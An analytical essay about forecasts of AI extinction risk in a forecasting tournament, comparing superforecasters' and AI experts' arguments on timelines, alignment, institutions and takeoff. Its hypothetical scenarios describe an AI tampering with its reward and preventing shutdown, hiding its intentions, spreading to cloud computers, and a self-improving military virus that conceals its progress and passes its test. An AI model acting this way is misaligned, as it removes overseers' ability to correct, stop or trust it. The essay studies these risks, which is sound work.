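Most of the arguments concern one of three conditions: that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century, that it has some physical means of killing billions of people, and that it has a reason to use them. If an event needs several conditions, a forecaster can multiply their probabilities, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in an estimate that Hadshar lists for comparison. He was estimating the chance of damage by power-seeking AI before 2070. He gave 65% to it becoming feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, 80% to there being strong incentives to build them, 40% to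 it being much harder to build systems that don't seek power than attractive ones that do, and 65% to some of them then seeking power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. The product is about 14%. Halving any one of the four factors would halve the result, so a sceptic could lower the forecast a lot by winning only one of the arguments.

### Whether advanced AI would arrive this century

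The case for artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving early rested mostly on scaling. When developers train larger models on more data with more computing power, performance improves along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Team 343 described the scaling hypothesis as the view that AGI can be built without another theoretical breakthrough. The team pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. Some members expected larger systems to keep gaining abilities this way until they reached general intelligence. Team 344 argued that ten years earlier, most researchers would have thought it very unlikely that any of four newer systems would exist by 2022: Google's language model PaLM, its mathematical offshoot Minerva, the code-writing AlphaCode and the image generator Imagen. The team concluded that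 only someone very sure of their own theory of intelligence could claim that AGI was still far away.

Team 343 also recorded a good reply, which Hadshar quotes. Earlier methods in machine learning improved quickly too, until they reached the limits of what they could do, and growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. A standard S-shaped curve has the form

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

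where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost equal to L·e^(k(t − t₀)). A curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint one doubling time later has nearly the same early values, so early data cannot reveal where the ceiling is. But that gives no reason to expect a low ceiling either.

Other doubters named particular obstacles. Team 340 expected that general AI would need at least one paradigm shift and probably several, and some members of team 341 thought it would need a better understanding of human mental processes. Team 341 also noted that nobody has digitised most human behaviour, so most problems have no training data. Citing AI Impacts, it added that if the trend continued, spending on the largest training runs would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. It expected states, protesters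 and criminals to attack AI projects, for example by corrupting their training data. Team 343 compared the challenge to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work.

The teams answered several of these points. Team 336 countered the claim that AI cannot generalise by citing Gato, a DeepMind system that handled many different tasks with a single network. Optical or quantum computing might make training cheaper. Team 336 also warned that most of its members might be drastically underestimating AI, because some of the supposed obstacles might not matter. A need for new breakthroughs would delay AGI but not rule it out, so it is a weak objection to a forecast with a deadline 78 years away.

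The teams disagreed about what to learn from earlier predictions. Team 336 noted that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims about imminent AGI had not come true, and team 340 thought AI experts and enthusiasts had generally been far too optimistic. Two members of team 342 wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, because they considered him overconfident. But team 343 argued that researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected, and team 344 cited a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind in which participants had predicted too little progress on most benchmarks.

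Both accounts can be true, because one is about predicted dates for AGI and the other is about predicted test scores a year or two ahead. The failed dates show that enthusiasts expected AGI too soon, but they don't rule out AGI well before 2100. The test scores are better evidence about the pace of progress in 2022, and later results supported the people who relied on them. When the tournament's short-range questions could be scored, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

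Few superforecasters seem to have concluded that AGI would never come, since their median probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2100 was about 75%. Doubts about AGI also matter less for catastrophe than for extinction, because a war that narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) helped to start might kill 800 million people but would be very unlikely to kill eight billion. Team 340 listed dangers from narrow AI if people used it in war, in work with pathogens or nuclear material, or throughout energy and food supplies. Team 341, however, argued that only AGI could cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

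### Whether AI could kill nearly everyone

Team 339 thought that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Even a superintelligent AI that was already killing people would need enormous resources to track down the rest, so it would have to make extinction an explicit aim. Team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction, belong to uncontacted tribes that do not rely on the rest of civilisation at all. Team 342 argued that one fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst imaginable pathogen. Even if so, the tournament would still have counted a tribe of a few hundred survivors as extinction.

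An AI would also have little reason to look for remote people. Team 343 reasoned that an AI at war with humanity would not bother to exterminate raccoons, and that people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea would be no more of a threat to it. The usual reply was that an AI would not need to hunt people down if it did something that killed people everywhere. Team 338 imagined an AI that lowers the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to protect the world's metals from corrosion, with no concern for the animals that breathe it.

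This dispute depends on whether isolated communities would survive or die independently of one another. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 such communities each have a 5% chance of surviving whatever kills everybody else. If their fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a single cause reaches all of them and they live or die together, the chance is 95%. The argument from remote populations is therefore strong against weapons that someone has to deliver place by place, but weak against a change in the air or the climate.

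The worried forecasters listed several ways AI could cause mass death, including new pathogens, nuclear war, the breakdown of supply chains and self-replicating nanotechnology. According to team 336, many forecasters mentioned a pathogen that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Team 343 replied that making one would take new knowledge and a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence. It doubted that any actor, even a very intelligent one, could build and spread a weapon that killed even 10% of humanity, especially without help from the intended victims. Team 343 had similar doubts about nanotechnology. Team 341, which had raised that danger, conceded that Eric Drexler, the engineer who first described it, had since retreated from his warning.

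The nuclear route to extinction needs less new technology. Team 337 argued that using AI in strategic planning could make nuclear war more likely, because armed forces adopt new technology without understanding it well and trust their own abilities too much. Team 342 answered that AI might also make a nuclear first strike less possible, or have little effect on deterrence. It expected AI to help defend against drones and pathogens, but admitted that anti-drone weapons lag drones by several years and that vaccines take time to produce.

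A researcher at the policy institute RAND later described in Scientific American an attempt to work out how AI might use nuclear war, pathogens and climate change to wipe out humanity. The researchers concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely dispersed. This supports the sceptical teams' view on nuclear weapons.

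Team 338 reported that some forecasters argued AGI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of. Evidence about known weapons can neither refute nor support this argument. How persuasive a forecaster finds it depends on how far they think intelligence can substitute for experiments, factories and time. Those who see these as the real constraints will agree with team 343. Team 341 took the other view, and described an AI that improves itself, gathers resources and becomes able to outwit people or break into their systems.

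Teams also disagreed about whether people could fight back. Team 336 argued that an AI trying to kill everyone would first have to take control of mining, chip supplies and robot factories, and that the United States, Russia, China and other military powers would try to stop it during that time. This argument is much weaker if the AI becomes powerful suddenly or hides its intentions.

Team 341 added that it would take only one careless developer to create such an AI. If each of 100 projects had a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. These numbers are again invented, but they show how someone could think any given system is almost certainly safe and still give a high forecast. The argument assumes that the other 99 projects and their AI systems could not contain the one that went wrong.

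### Whether an AI would have a reason to

Team 337 thought it unlikely that all AI systems would have ill intent, and asked what they could gain by acting against people. It argued that if AI systems did involve themselves in human affairs, they would probably prefer to control people, who could be useful to them, rather than destroy them. Controlling people would meet neither of the tournament's thresholds.

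The main arguments that AI could cause extinction don't require it to have ill intent. They rely on instrumental convergence, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will develop similar sub-goals. Gaining resources and avoiding destruction or interference help with almost any goal, so an AI could come into conflict with people over these things while pursuing an unrelated aim.

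Team 341's AI expert worked out one version of this. Developers often train AI systems with a reward, a number that rises when the system does what they want. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI would find it cheaper to tamper with the source of its reward than to earn the reward as intended.
2. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down.
3. The AI would foresee this.
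4. It could protect its reward only by preventing people from interfering, which would probably be catastrophic for them.

The argument can fail at the first step or the last. Training with a reward makes some behaviour more likely, but the trained system will not necessarily value the reward itself. Someone whose parents praised them for honesty, for example, may come to care about honesty rather than praise. An AI that wanted to avoid interference might hide, copy itself or win people over, none of which requires mass killing.

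Even if every step of the argument is correct, it better supports a forecast of catastrophe than one of extinction. An AI that wants to stay switched on has reason to disable the people who could switch it off, such as engineers, governments and armed forces, but, as team 339 pointed out, it would have no reason to see remote islanders as a threat.

Some teams described ways AI could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing resources or other goals. Team 341 described an AI that needs ever more computing power to keep adding to its reward and ends up turning all available matter into computers. Team 343 suggested that AI systems might cool the planet because servers run better at low temperatures, and team 342 worried that rival AI systems might wipe out humanity while fighting one another. Each scenario assumes an AI that can reshape a planet and has a goal with no natural stopping point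 or regard for human life. How likely developers are to build such an AI depends on how hard alignment is, which the teams debated separately.

Team 337 wondered why AI systems would compete for Earth's resources when space has far more and they might be better suited to living there than people are. But an AI with unlimited demand for matter would use the resources of both, starting on Earth because its first factories would be here. The objection is stronger against an AI with modest needs, which would be less dangerous anyway.

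These arguments about motive all concern AI that acts against human wishes, but a person or government could also use AI to kill for their own reasons. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published by Axios in September 2026, likewise divides experts' fears between people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Deliberate misuse could plausibly lead to catastrophe because some governments might accept hundreds of millions of deaths in a war. It is much less likely to lead to extinction, because hardly anyone wants that.

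### Which arguments could explain the gap

The arguments about remote populations and the 5,000-person threshold apply almost entirely to extinction, since an AI could kill 800 million people without reaching any island or desert. Some members of team 341 raised a similar objection to the catastrophe question, arguing that killing even 10% of humanity would be a huge logistical task with little precedent, but the objection is much weaker there.

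Arguments about whether an AI catastrophe would end in extinction explain little of the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts for 2100, because the two groups nearly agreed on that probability. If the AI experts had adopted the superforecasters' estimate of it and kept their own forecast for catastrophe, their extinction forecast would have fallen only from 3% to about 2%.

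In their follow-up study to the tournament, Rosenberg and colleagues name how hard it would be to kill everyone as one of the main points of disagreement, although FRI had chosen the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly about AI risk.

Only arguments that also apply to catastrophe could explain most of the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' extinction forecasts for 2100. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive could not produce a gap this large by itself. More of it could come from doubts that AI systems would ever have reason to turn on people, or from confidence that people would stop them. A superforecaster who thought an AI attack six times less likely than the experts did, for either reason, would give forecasts about six times lower for both catastrophe and extinction. The median forecasts are close to this pattern, but they are not enough to distinguish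 between the two explanations.

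## How did the rationales treat alignment difficulty and the response of institutions?

A forecaster can expect advanced AI this century and still think extinction very unlikely. Engineers may solve alignment, so that AI systems never act against people, or governments, companies and armed forces may keep badly aligned systems away from anything they could use to kill. The teams wrote about both possibilities, although Hadshar reports that their debate centred on whether advanced AI would arrive and how it could cause mass death. She quotes passages on alignment and human control from six of the nine teams, and none of the passages includes a probability.

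### Whether safety research would keep pace

Team 344 thought that AI systems were gaining abilities very rapidly and that safety research, which aims to make them reliable and controllable, was not keeping up, though it had perhaps sped up over the previous two years. The team cited the Hypermind contest as evidence, since participants had underestimated progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the one somewhat related to safety.

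Researchers made less progress on the safety benchmark than the contestants expected. The team called this an isolated data point. It is also indirect, since the contestants may have expected a great deal. Only a longer record on several benchmarks could show that safety research lags in general.

Several members of team 339 were more hopeful. Because safety and alignment had become hot topics, they expected the field to keep developing and perhaps produce breakthroughs. The team added that forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they have no base rate (a record of how often similar events have happened). One reason may be that forecasters who list scenarios think of more disasters than rescues, since in 2022 they could describe an AI attack in detail but not a safeguard that had yet to be invented.

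This is a fair warning about method, but it doesn't establish that the problem will be solved in time. Attention brings money and people to a problem but doesn't guarantee a solution by a given date. Nuclear fusion has had both for decades and still isn't a commercial source of power.

People also tend to build defences after an attack or an accident, but team 336 argued that with sufficiently powerful AI systems there may not be many chances to try again if the first attempt to make them safe fails. The team thought people's habit of misjudging risks would make the problem worse.

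The chance of disaster can depend heavily on whether designers get another try after a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 20% chance of getting the safety of a powerful system badly wrong on each attempt. If they can switch off a bad system and start again, the chance that they fail three times in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the first bad system can stop them from switching it off, the chance of disaster is 20%.

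The weak point in team 336's argument is that weaker systems come first. If a weak system tampers with its own reward in a laboratory, its developers can study and fix the problem before they build anything stronger. The worry about having few chances therefore depends on the claim that lessons from weak systems stop applying to powerful ones, perhaps because a powerful system can detect when it is being tested. Hadshar quotes no team on whether those lessons would still apply.

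The optimists in team 337 relied less on research than on ways of containing AI systems after developers have built them. They thought control and coexistence more likely than conflict, and the team's rationale mentions three means of achieving it:

- Developers could confine each AI to specific functions. This would make it safer, but a company that has built a general system will want to sell its generality.
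- Developers could build in fail-safes, such as an off switch. The argument by team 341's AI expert, that a capable AI would foresee a shutdown and prevent it, is a direct challenge to this idea.
- Other AGIs could act as checks on a dangerous one. This works only if the checkers don't have the same flaw, and developers who train all their systems in similar ways may well give them similar flaws. Team 342 feared that rival AI systems might fight one another and wipe out humanity in the process.

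Hadshar lists the last idea under the heading that AI systems may help with AI safety, but the quotation she gives is only about AI systems that police other AI systems. It doesn't mention AI doing safety research.

On alignment, the teams wrote almost entirely about how fast safety research would move and very little about how hard the problem is. Apart from the reward-tampering argument, the quoted passages don't explain why alignment should be difficult or easy. Forecasters who agree on how many people will be working on alignment in 2040 could still disagree completely about whether those people will have succeeded.

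### Whether people would stay in control

The optimists and pessimists in team 337 disagreed about regulation. The optimists generally seemed to think that regulation and control would develop if AI became a risk. The pessimists did not seem to think that regulation was possible.

These views are not exact opposites. The optimists claimed that rules would arrive when people needed them, while the pessimists may have meant that governments would never agree on rules, or that no rules could restrain a secret military project or an AI cleverer than its inspectors. The quoted passages give no reasons for either view, and the word "seem" suggests that the summary's writer was partly guessing at what teammates believed. On the catastrophe question, the same team wrote that it was possible, perhaps likely, that laws, regulations and technical guardrails would limit the risk as AI grew out of its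 infancy.

A member of Team 341 made the most specific proposal, that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws that discourage some research and steer the rest in safer directions. The member could imagine a law against training AI systems "to optimize humans", which presumably means training them to steer people's behaviour, and hoped for one but did not predict it. Such a law might work for as long as talented researchers want to live in a handful of countries. It would not bind a government that runs its own project, and the same team had warned that one careless developer could be enough.

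Other arguments for low forecasts assumed that sensible people would never hand over control, even without new laws. Some members of team 338 thought that a human would always remain "in the loop" and have to approve important decisions. A member of team 344 could not see anyone giving AI enough control over anything dangerous. The less worried members of team 341 expected people to understand the risks well enough to prevent many of the scenarios the others had imagined. Team 336, by contrast, saw people's poor judgment of risk as a reason for alarm.

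Two teams disagreed about AI's role in nuclear weapons decisions. Team 344 saw no reason to give an AI access to the weapons. It argued that nuclear warfare has built-in delays, so a machine's speed brings no benefit, while a system that misread its sensors could start a war. Team 338 observed that militaries were already looking for faster ways to decide how to respond to a suspected attack. It expected this to lead them to use AI in the decision, perhaps because commanders would wrongly believe that AI was less likely than people to launch by mistake.

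Both teams could be right, because a government might never let an AI launch anything and still depend on one to tell the president whether an attack is under way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is enough time for a computer to analyze the warning but leaves a president little time to decide. The less worried members of team 341 expected only that AI would not get "sole discretion" over nuclear weapons, and this arrangement is consistent with that. A president with ten minutes to accept or reject the AI's assessment would still make the decision, but would have few ways to check whether the assessment was correct. Since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, this route to war matters more for the catastrophe forecasts than for the extinction forecasts.

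Team 339 described a slower loss of control that needs no emergency. People would hand over responsibility to AI for efficiency and convenience until AI systems could control what people need to survive and prosper. No one would have to choose to put AI in charge. Each step would save somebody time or money and make going back more expensive. The members who trusted people to refuse were thinking of a single alarming request, such as access to warheads, which a gradual handover would not involve.

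An AI might also take control that nobody had given it. Team 341 imagined a military program with lax governance and safety rules that builds "Stuxnet II", a successor to the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The program trains the virus to override industrial control systems and start a nuclear war against a hostile country. The virus learns to improve itself while concealing its progress, passes its test and decides to prove itself in a real situation. It attacks on 1 May without its makers' knowledge, using the military parades for International Workers' Day as cover.

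The story's obvious weaknesses are that it assumes a virus could reach nuclear launch systems and gives the virus a very human wish to show what it can do. But it answers the argument that no one would be foolish enough to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, since the people in the story give it only a test. It also needs both an engineering failure, because the virus has the wrong goal, and an institutional one, because the program isn't supervised well enough for anyone to notice.

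Several forecasters doubted that the people in charge would try to be careful. One member of team 341 saw a significant risk in large corporations sponsoring and developing AI, since their main goal is to make money from it and a corporate AI tool could become ungovernable. Some members of team 337 worried about the pressure on individuals, nations and companies to profit in the short term at the expense of future generations. Hadshar classes these remarks under alignment, reasoning that AI developers are themselves not aligned with humanity. If alignment means making an AI do what its developers intend, though, the remarks belong under institutions, because a perfectly aligned AI would still be dangerous in the hands of a company with reckless intentions.

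Team 337 gave two further reasons why society might spend too little on prevention. People may discount the threat because it is strange, and even those who believe in it may not put it first because, as one forecaster wrote, they have their own deaths from car accidents or cancer to worry about. Hadshar calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted but each person gains by leaving it to others. A company that delays a product for a year of safety tests bears the whole cost, but its competitors and everyone else share the benefit of a safer world. The same logic applies between countries, and Team 339 mentioned arms races in its discussion of when AGI might arrive.

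Forecasters' confidence in institutions may have little to do with AI itself. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger mentions the hypothesis that forecasters disagree because of their wider views about the world, including how well regulation generally works. He adds that participants' forecasts of different risks were correlated. But general trust in governments cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered the superforecasters' forecasts of nuclear and AI catastrophe by a similar factor. Their median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was half the nuclear experts', while their median for an AI catastrophe was less than a fifth of the AI experts'.

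### The speed of takeoff

Team 337's optimists expected regulation if and when AI became a risk. That requires a period in which people can see the danger and still do something about it. The length of that period depends on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI.

Several teams described how takeoff could be sudden. Team 336 explained recursive self-improvement, in which an AI of about human intelligence redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that added intelligence to do so again. It called this a path of "potentially explosive growth". One guess from team 338 was that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power (100,000 to a quadrillion times as much), or equally large improvements in algorithms, would soon produce AI that could speed up AI research, starting a feedback loop. That range is too wide to indicate much about the date.

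Team 343 pointed out that an AI could grow without building anything, by spreading to existing cloud computers and finding algorithms that get more intelligence out of the same machines. This weakens one of the best arguments for low forecasts, team 336's claim that the great powers would have time to stop a hostile AI. An AI that needed only rented computers might grow faster and be harder to notice than one that needed factories.

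Team 336 raised the possibility that a company could unexpectedly reach AGI just by making a model four times as large, in which case companies and society might not be ready. That would have been a small increase at the time, since GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Team 339 thought people would probably be unable to control AI systems that quickly became more powerful than expected, and team 338 doubted that people could act fast enough to bring one under control.

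Whether an institution responds in time depends on how long it takes to act and how long it has after the first warning. Suppose the first alarming incident happens when AI systems reach some level of ability, they become able to overpower people at 16 times that level (four doublings), and a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law. If ability doubles every year, the government has four years and finishes with two to spare. If ability doubles every month, an equally competent government with an equally clear warning has only four months. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure ability on such a simple scale.

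Takeoff speed affects alignment in the same way. If AI systems improve slowly over ten years, developers can learn from harmless failures along the way. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, developers go almost directly from systems too weak to be dangerous to systems too strong to correct. Team 336 feared this situation when it wrote of having few chances. A forecaster who expects a sudden takeoff therefore has reason to be more pessimistic about both engineers and governments.

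Hadshar lists arguments that advanced AI would emerge suddenly, but none that it would emerge slowly. The sceptics did make arguments for slow emergence while discussing other topics. Team 343 said that a new pathogen would need a great deal of laboratory work, and the same could be true of any step that depends on physical experiments. Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, wrote that he would have preferred to discuss core cruxes, "such as when AGI would become dangerous if not aligned", and how suddenly it would pass from human to superhuman levels.

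### An invented example with three factors

The tournament had no question on how likely extinction would be if alignment proved hard or if governments failed to regulate AI. The conditions in the postmortem survey's questions concerned only the arrival of AGI or transformative AI by 2070. The sixfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction after AGI could therefore come from different views on alignment, institutions or both.

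Readers can't infer forecasters' views on alignment difficulty and institutional response from their extinction forecasts alone, as an invented example shows. Four forecasters each multiply three probabilities: that advanced AI arrives this century, that it is then dangerously misaligned, and that institutions then fail to contain it. For simplicity, everyone dies if all three happen, and nobody dies otherwise.

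| Forecaster (invented) | Advanced AI arrives | It is dangerously misaligned | Institutions fail | Extinction | Extinction if institutions were certain to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3% | 15% |
| Jonas | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Kim | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 15% |
| Lena | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.375% | 3.75% |

Ines's forecast is 3%, the same as the AI experts' median. Jonas thinks alignment will go well, so he cuts Ines's second factor tenfold. Kim agrees with Ines that alignment is hard but trusts governments, and cuts her third factor tenfold. Jonas and Kim both end up at 0.3%, so anyone who saw only their forecasts would think they agreed.

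The last column shows that they don't. If all four learned that no government or company would do anything about AI, Jonas would go from 0.3% to 1.5% and Kim from 0.3% to 15%, the same figure as Ines. If they learned instead that alignment was impossible, Jonas would go to 10% and Kim only to 1%. It would be a waste of time for Ines to explain to Kim how hard alignment is, since Kim already believes it.

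Lena doesn't disagree strongly with Ines about any of the three factors, but she is half as confident of each, which makes an eightfold difference overall. That is almost exactly the ratio between the AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Real forecasters may often resemble Lena. The optimists in team 337 doubted that AGI would arrive, expected people to control it if it did, and trusted regulation to develop. If the two camps differed a little on every factor, no single crux would explain the gap between them.

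Takeoff complicates the multiplication. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 20% chance of a sudden takeoff, in which case misalignment has a probability of 0.7 and institutional failure 0.8. In a slow takeoff the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. Averaged over the two cases, misalignment has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3, and institutional failure 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. These are the numbers in her row of the table. But the probability of both together is

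0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.12

which is twice the 0.06 that she gets by multiplying the averages. Her forecast should then be 6%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the sudden takeoff. Her mistake was to use the general probability that institutions fail, 0.2, when she needed the probability that they fail in a world where AI is dangerously misaligned, which is 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4. A forecaster who judges alignment and government separately, without asking what they have in common, can easily make the same mistake.

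Some participants broke their forecasts into factors. One recalled, in a comment on Hadshar's account, that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied the structure of Joe Carlsmith's estimate and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, while his first four factors give a 14% chance of enormous damage. These figures imply a bit more than a one-in-three chance that such damage would end in permanent disaster, and much of what institutions could still do would fall within that last step. The same participant suspected that long chains of steps produce forecasts near 5% whatever the subject, because people assign close to 50% to any step they cannot picture clearly. Four steps at 50% each multiply to about 6%.

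The factors also call for different kinds of knowledge. One reader of Hadshar's account argued that geopolitics has familiar precedents and AI has few, so a good record on elections or wars may not carry over to AI. Another replied that extinction by a rogue AI would require a struggle with humanity, and that superforecasters are better judges of the third factor because AI experts know about software, not about managing geopolitical threats. Both points have some force, because anyone estimating whether governments could contain an AI needs to know how governments behave and how capable the AI would be.

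### Forecasts that already include a response

The 0.38% and the 3% are unconditional forecasts of the probability that AI will cause extinction, so each participant had to factor in a guess about what governments, companies and researchers would do about the danger. A low forecast may therefore come from someone who thinks the danger is small, or from someone who thinks it is large but expects the world to deal with it.

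A forecaster might give governments a 90% chance of regulating AI effectively, and put the risk of extinction at 0.2% with effective regulation and 2% without it. Her overall forecast would be 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. A colleague who thinks regulation would make no difference could also forecast 0.38%. The two would give opposite answers to an official who asked whether to regulate AI. If the official looked only at their forecasts and dropped the plan, the first forecaster's estimate would rise from 0.38% to 2%.

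A commenter on an essay about expert estimates of AI risk by the commentator Richard Hanania made the same point. Some unknown share of optimistic forecasts, the commenter wrote, must already allow for governments banning or severely restricting the technology, so it is a mistake to argue from low forecasts that regulation is unnecessary. FRI's follow-up study provides some evidence that forecasters reason this way. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts during that study said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

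Expected responses to AI also affected forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar quotes team 336's argument that training runs might be smaller because growing fears about AI could lead to legislation or a public backlash. Team 344 thought AGI could be delayed if people deliberately slowed progress. A forecaster who expects strong regulation may therefore lower the first factor in the table as well as the third, and a forecast that looks like doubt about the technology may partly reflect confidence in the political response.

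The low forecasts are still evidence about the danger, because some of the reasons behind them, such as doubts that AGI will come this century or the difficulty of killing people in remote places, don't depend on government action. The teams did not weight their arguments, so the rationales don't show how much of the superforecasters' 0.38% came from such reasons and how much from trust in regulators or engineers. Participants evidently did not treat a low probability as a reason to do nothing, since both camps gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing risk.

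Hadshar adds that the case for acting also depends on tractability, meaning how far effort can reduce the risk. If no one could change the risk from AI, its size would not matter to a person deciding where to spend money. A cheap law that halved a 0.38% risk would be worth passing, unlike an expensive one that left a 3% risk unchanged.

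## Why did four months of debate change so few forecasts?

### How far the forecasts moved

Participants could revise their forecasts at each of the three stages after the first, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in its announcement of the results that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, call the convergence minimal. They are most puzzled that rational forecasters with an incentive to persuade each other still disagreed after months of argument and millions of words.

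The camps' final median forecasts of extinction by AI were 0.38% and 3%. A group's median can stay the same even if many of its members change their forecasts. If thirty superforecasters had gone from 0.01% to 0.1%, their group's median would not have changed, because they would still have been below it. FRI's remark about the most active participants is therefore better evidence than the medians of whether people changed their forecasts.

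Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive did change, but the changes did not bring the camps together. Hadshar reports that on two such questions, the spread of answers among superforecasters narrowed by 38% and 42% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts widened by 35% and 207%.

Only nine AI experts answered one of the timeline questions and only five answered the other, so a single person could greatly change the spread of their forecasts. For example, if five experts put the probability of AGI by some date at 80%, 85%, 87%, 90% and 95%, and the first drops to 52% while the rest stay where they are, the standard deviation triples, an increase of about 200%. The superforecasters' narrowing is more reliable because far more of them answered.

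### What ideal forecasters would have done

A theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 explains why the result looks strange. It concerns two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has any private information, and who revise them by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if each person's depends on information that the other has never seen. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

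For example, suppose a jar of red and blue balls is either two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and Ann and Bob think the two cases equally likely. Each privately draws a ball and puts it back. Ann draws red, so her probability that the jar is mostly red rises to 2/3. Bob draws blue, so his falls to 1/3.

1. Ann announces 2/3. Bob works out that she must have drawn red, which cancels his blue, and moves to 1/2.
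2. Bob announces 1/2. Ann knows that he would have said 4/5 if he had drawn red too, so he must have drawn blue. She also moves to 1/2.

Neither ever showed the other a ball. The announced numbers carried all the information they needed.

The general proof starts with all the situations that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's probability is the same number, a, in each of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Her average over all of them is therefore a, and by the same reasoning Bob's is b. Both averages are the probability of the event given the same common knowledge and the same prior, so a and b are equal.

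If the participants had reasoned like Ann and Bob, a superforecaster who learned that an AI expert's forecast was 3% would have considered what evidence might have led the expert to that number, and raised their own forecast. The expert would have likewise lowered theirs after learning of the superforecaster's 0.38%. By the end of the debate, their forecasts would have been the same or nearly the same.

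The tournament did not fully meet any of the theorem's conditions. The 169 participants very probably did not all begin with the same prior about something that has never happened. Their own accounts show that they did not all regard one another as ideal reasoners. The forecasts were not common knowledge either, since some participants guessed badly when FRI asked them what the others believed.

Different priors alone would be enough to keep the camps apart, without anyone being stubborn. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If two people agree on that ratio, they multiply their odds by the same number, and the proportion between their odds never changes. This table starts from the two medians and supposes that both camps read each piece of evidence in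 the same way:

| Strength of the shared evidence for extinction | Superforecaster | AI expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 |
| 2 times likelier if extinction is coming | 0.76% | 5.8% | 5.1 |
| 8 times | 3.0% | 20% | 17 |
| 100 times | 28% | 76% | 48 |
| 1,000 times | 79% | 97% | 18 |

Moderately worrying evidence, which both accept, would push the two further apart in percentage points. Only overwhelming evidence would bring them back together.

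Debate can close the gap only if one side knows something the other doesn't or learns to weigh shared evidence differently. Participants did sometimes have private information. A participating biology expert wrote afterwards that they had failed to convince the superforecasters of the risk from synthetic biology, partly because of the tournament's policy on hazardous information. On AI, much of what the teams argued over was already public, including scaling laws, GPT-3 and Joe Carlsmith's estimate.

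People disagree about whether the arguments were new to the participants. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, thinks many of them had barely encountered the case for AI extinction before, and that even a clever person could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One of his readers replied that the arguments are not hard to understand, and that participants surely knew the idea from films and found it implausible. If that reader is right, it makes sense that the debate changed few forecasts, because participants had already taken the arguments into account.

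### How much evidence would have closed the gap

The medians determine the size of the required shift. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

- The superforecasters' odds were 0.0038 / 0.9962, or about 1 to 262.
- The AI experts' odds were 0.03 / 0.97, or about 1 to 32.
- The second figure divided by the first is 8.1.

Evidence for extinction with a likelihood ratio of about eight would have moved the median superforecaster from 0.38% to 3%, and equally strong evidence against it would have moved the median expert from 3% to 0.38%. Evidence only 2.8 times likelier on the other's view would have moved each of them halfway, measured in log odds, to about 1.1%.

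A likelihood ratio of eight is not much evidence. A positive result on a medical test has that ratio if 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people test positive. Three independent pieces of evidence would also reach it if each were twice as likely on one view as on the other. By that measure, it is surprising that months of argument did not produce that much evidence.

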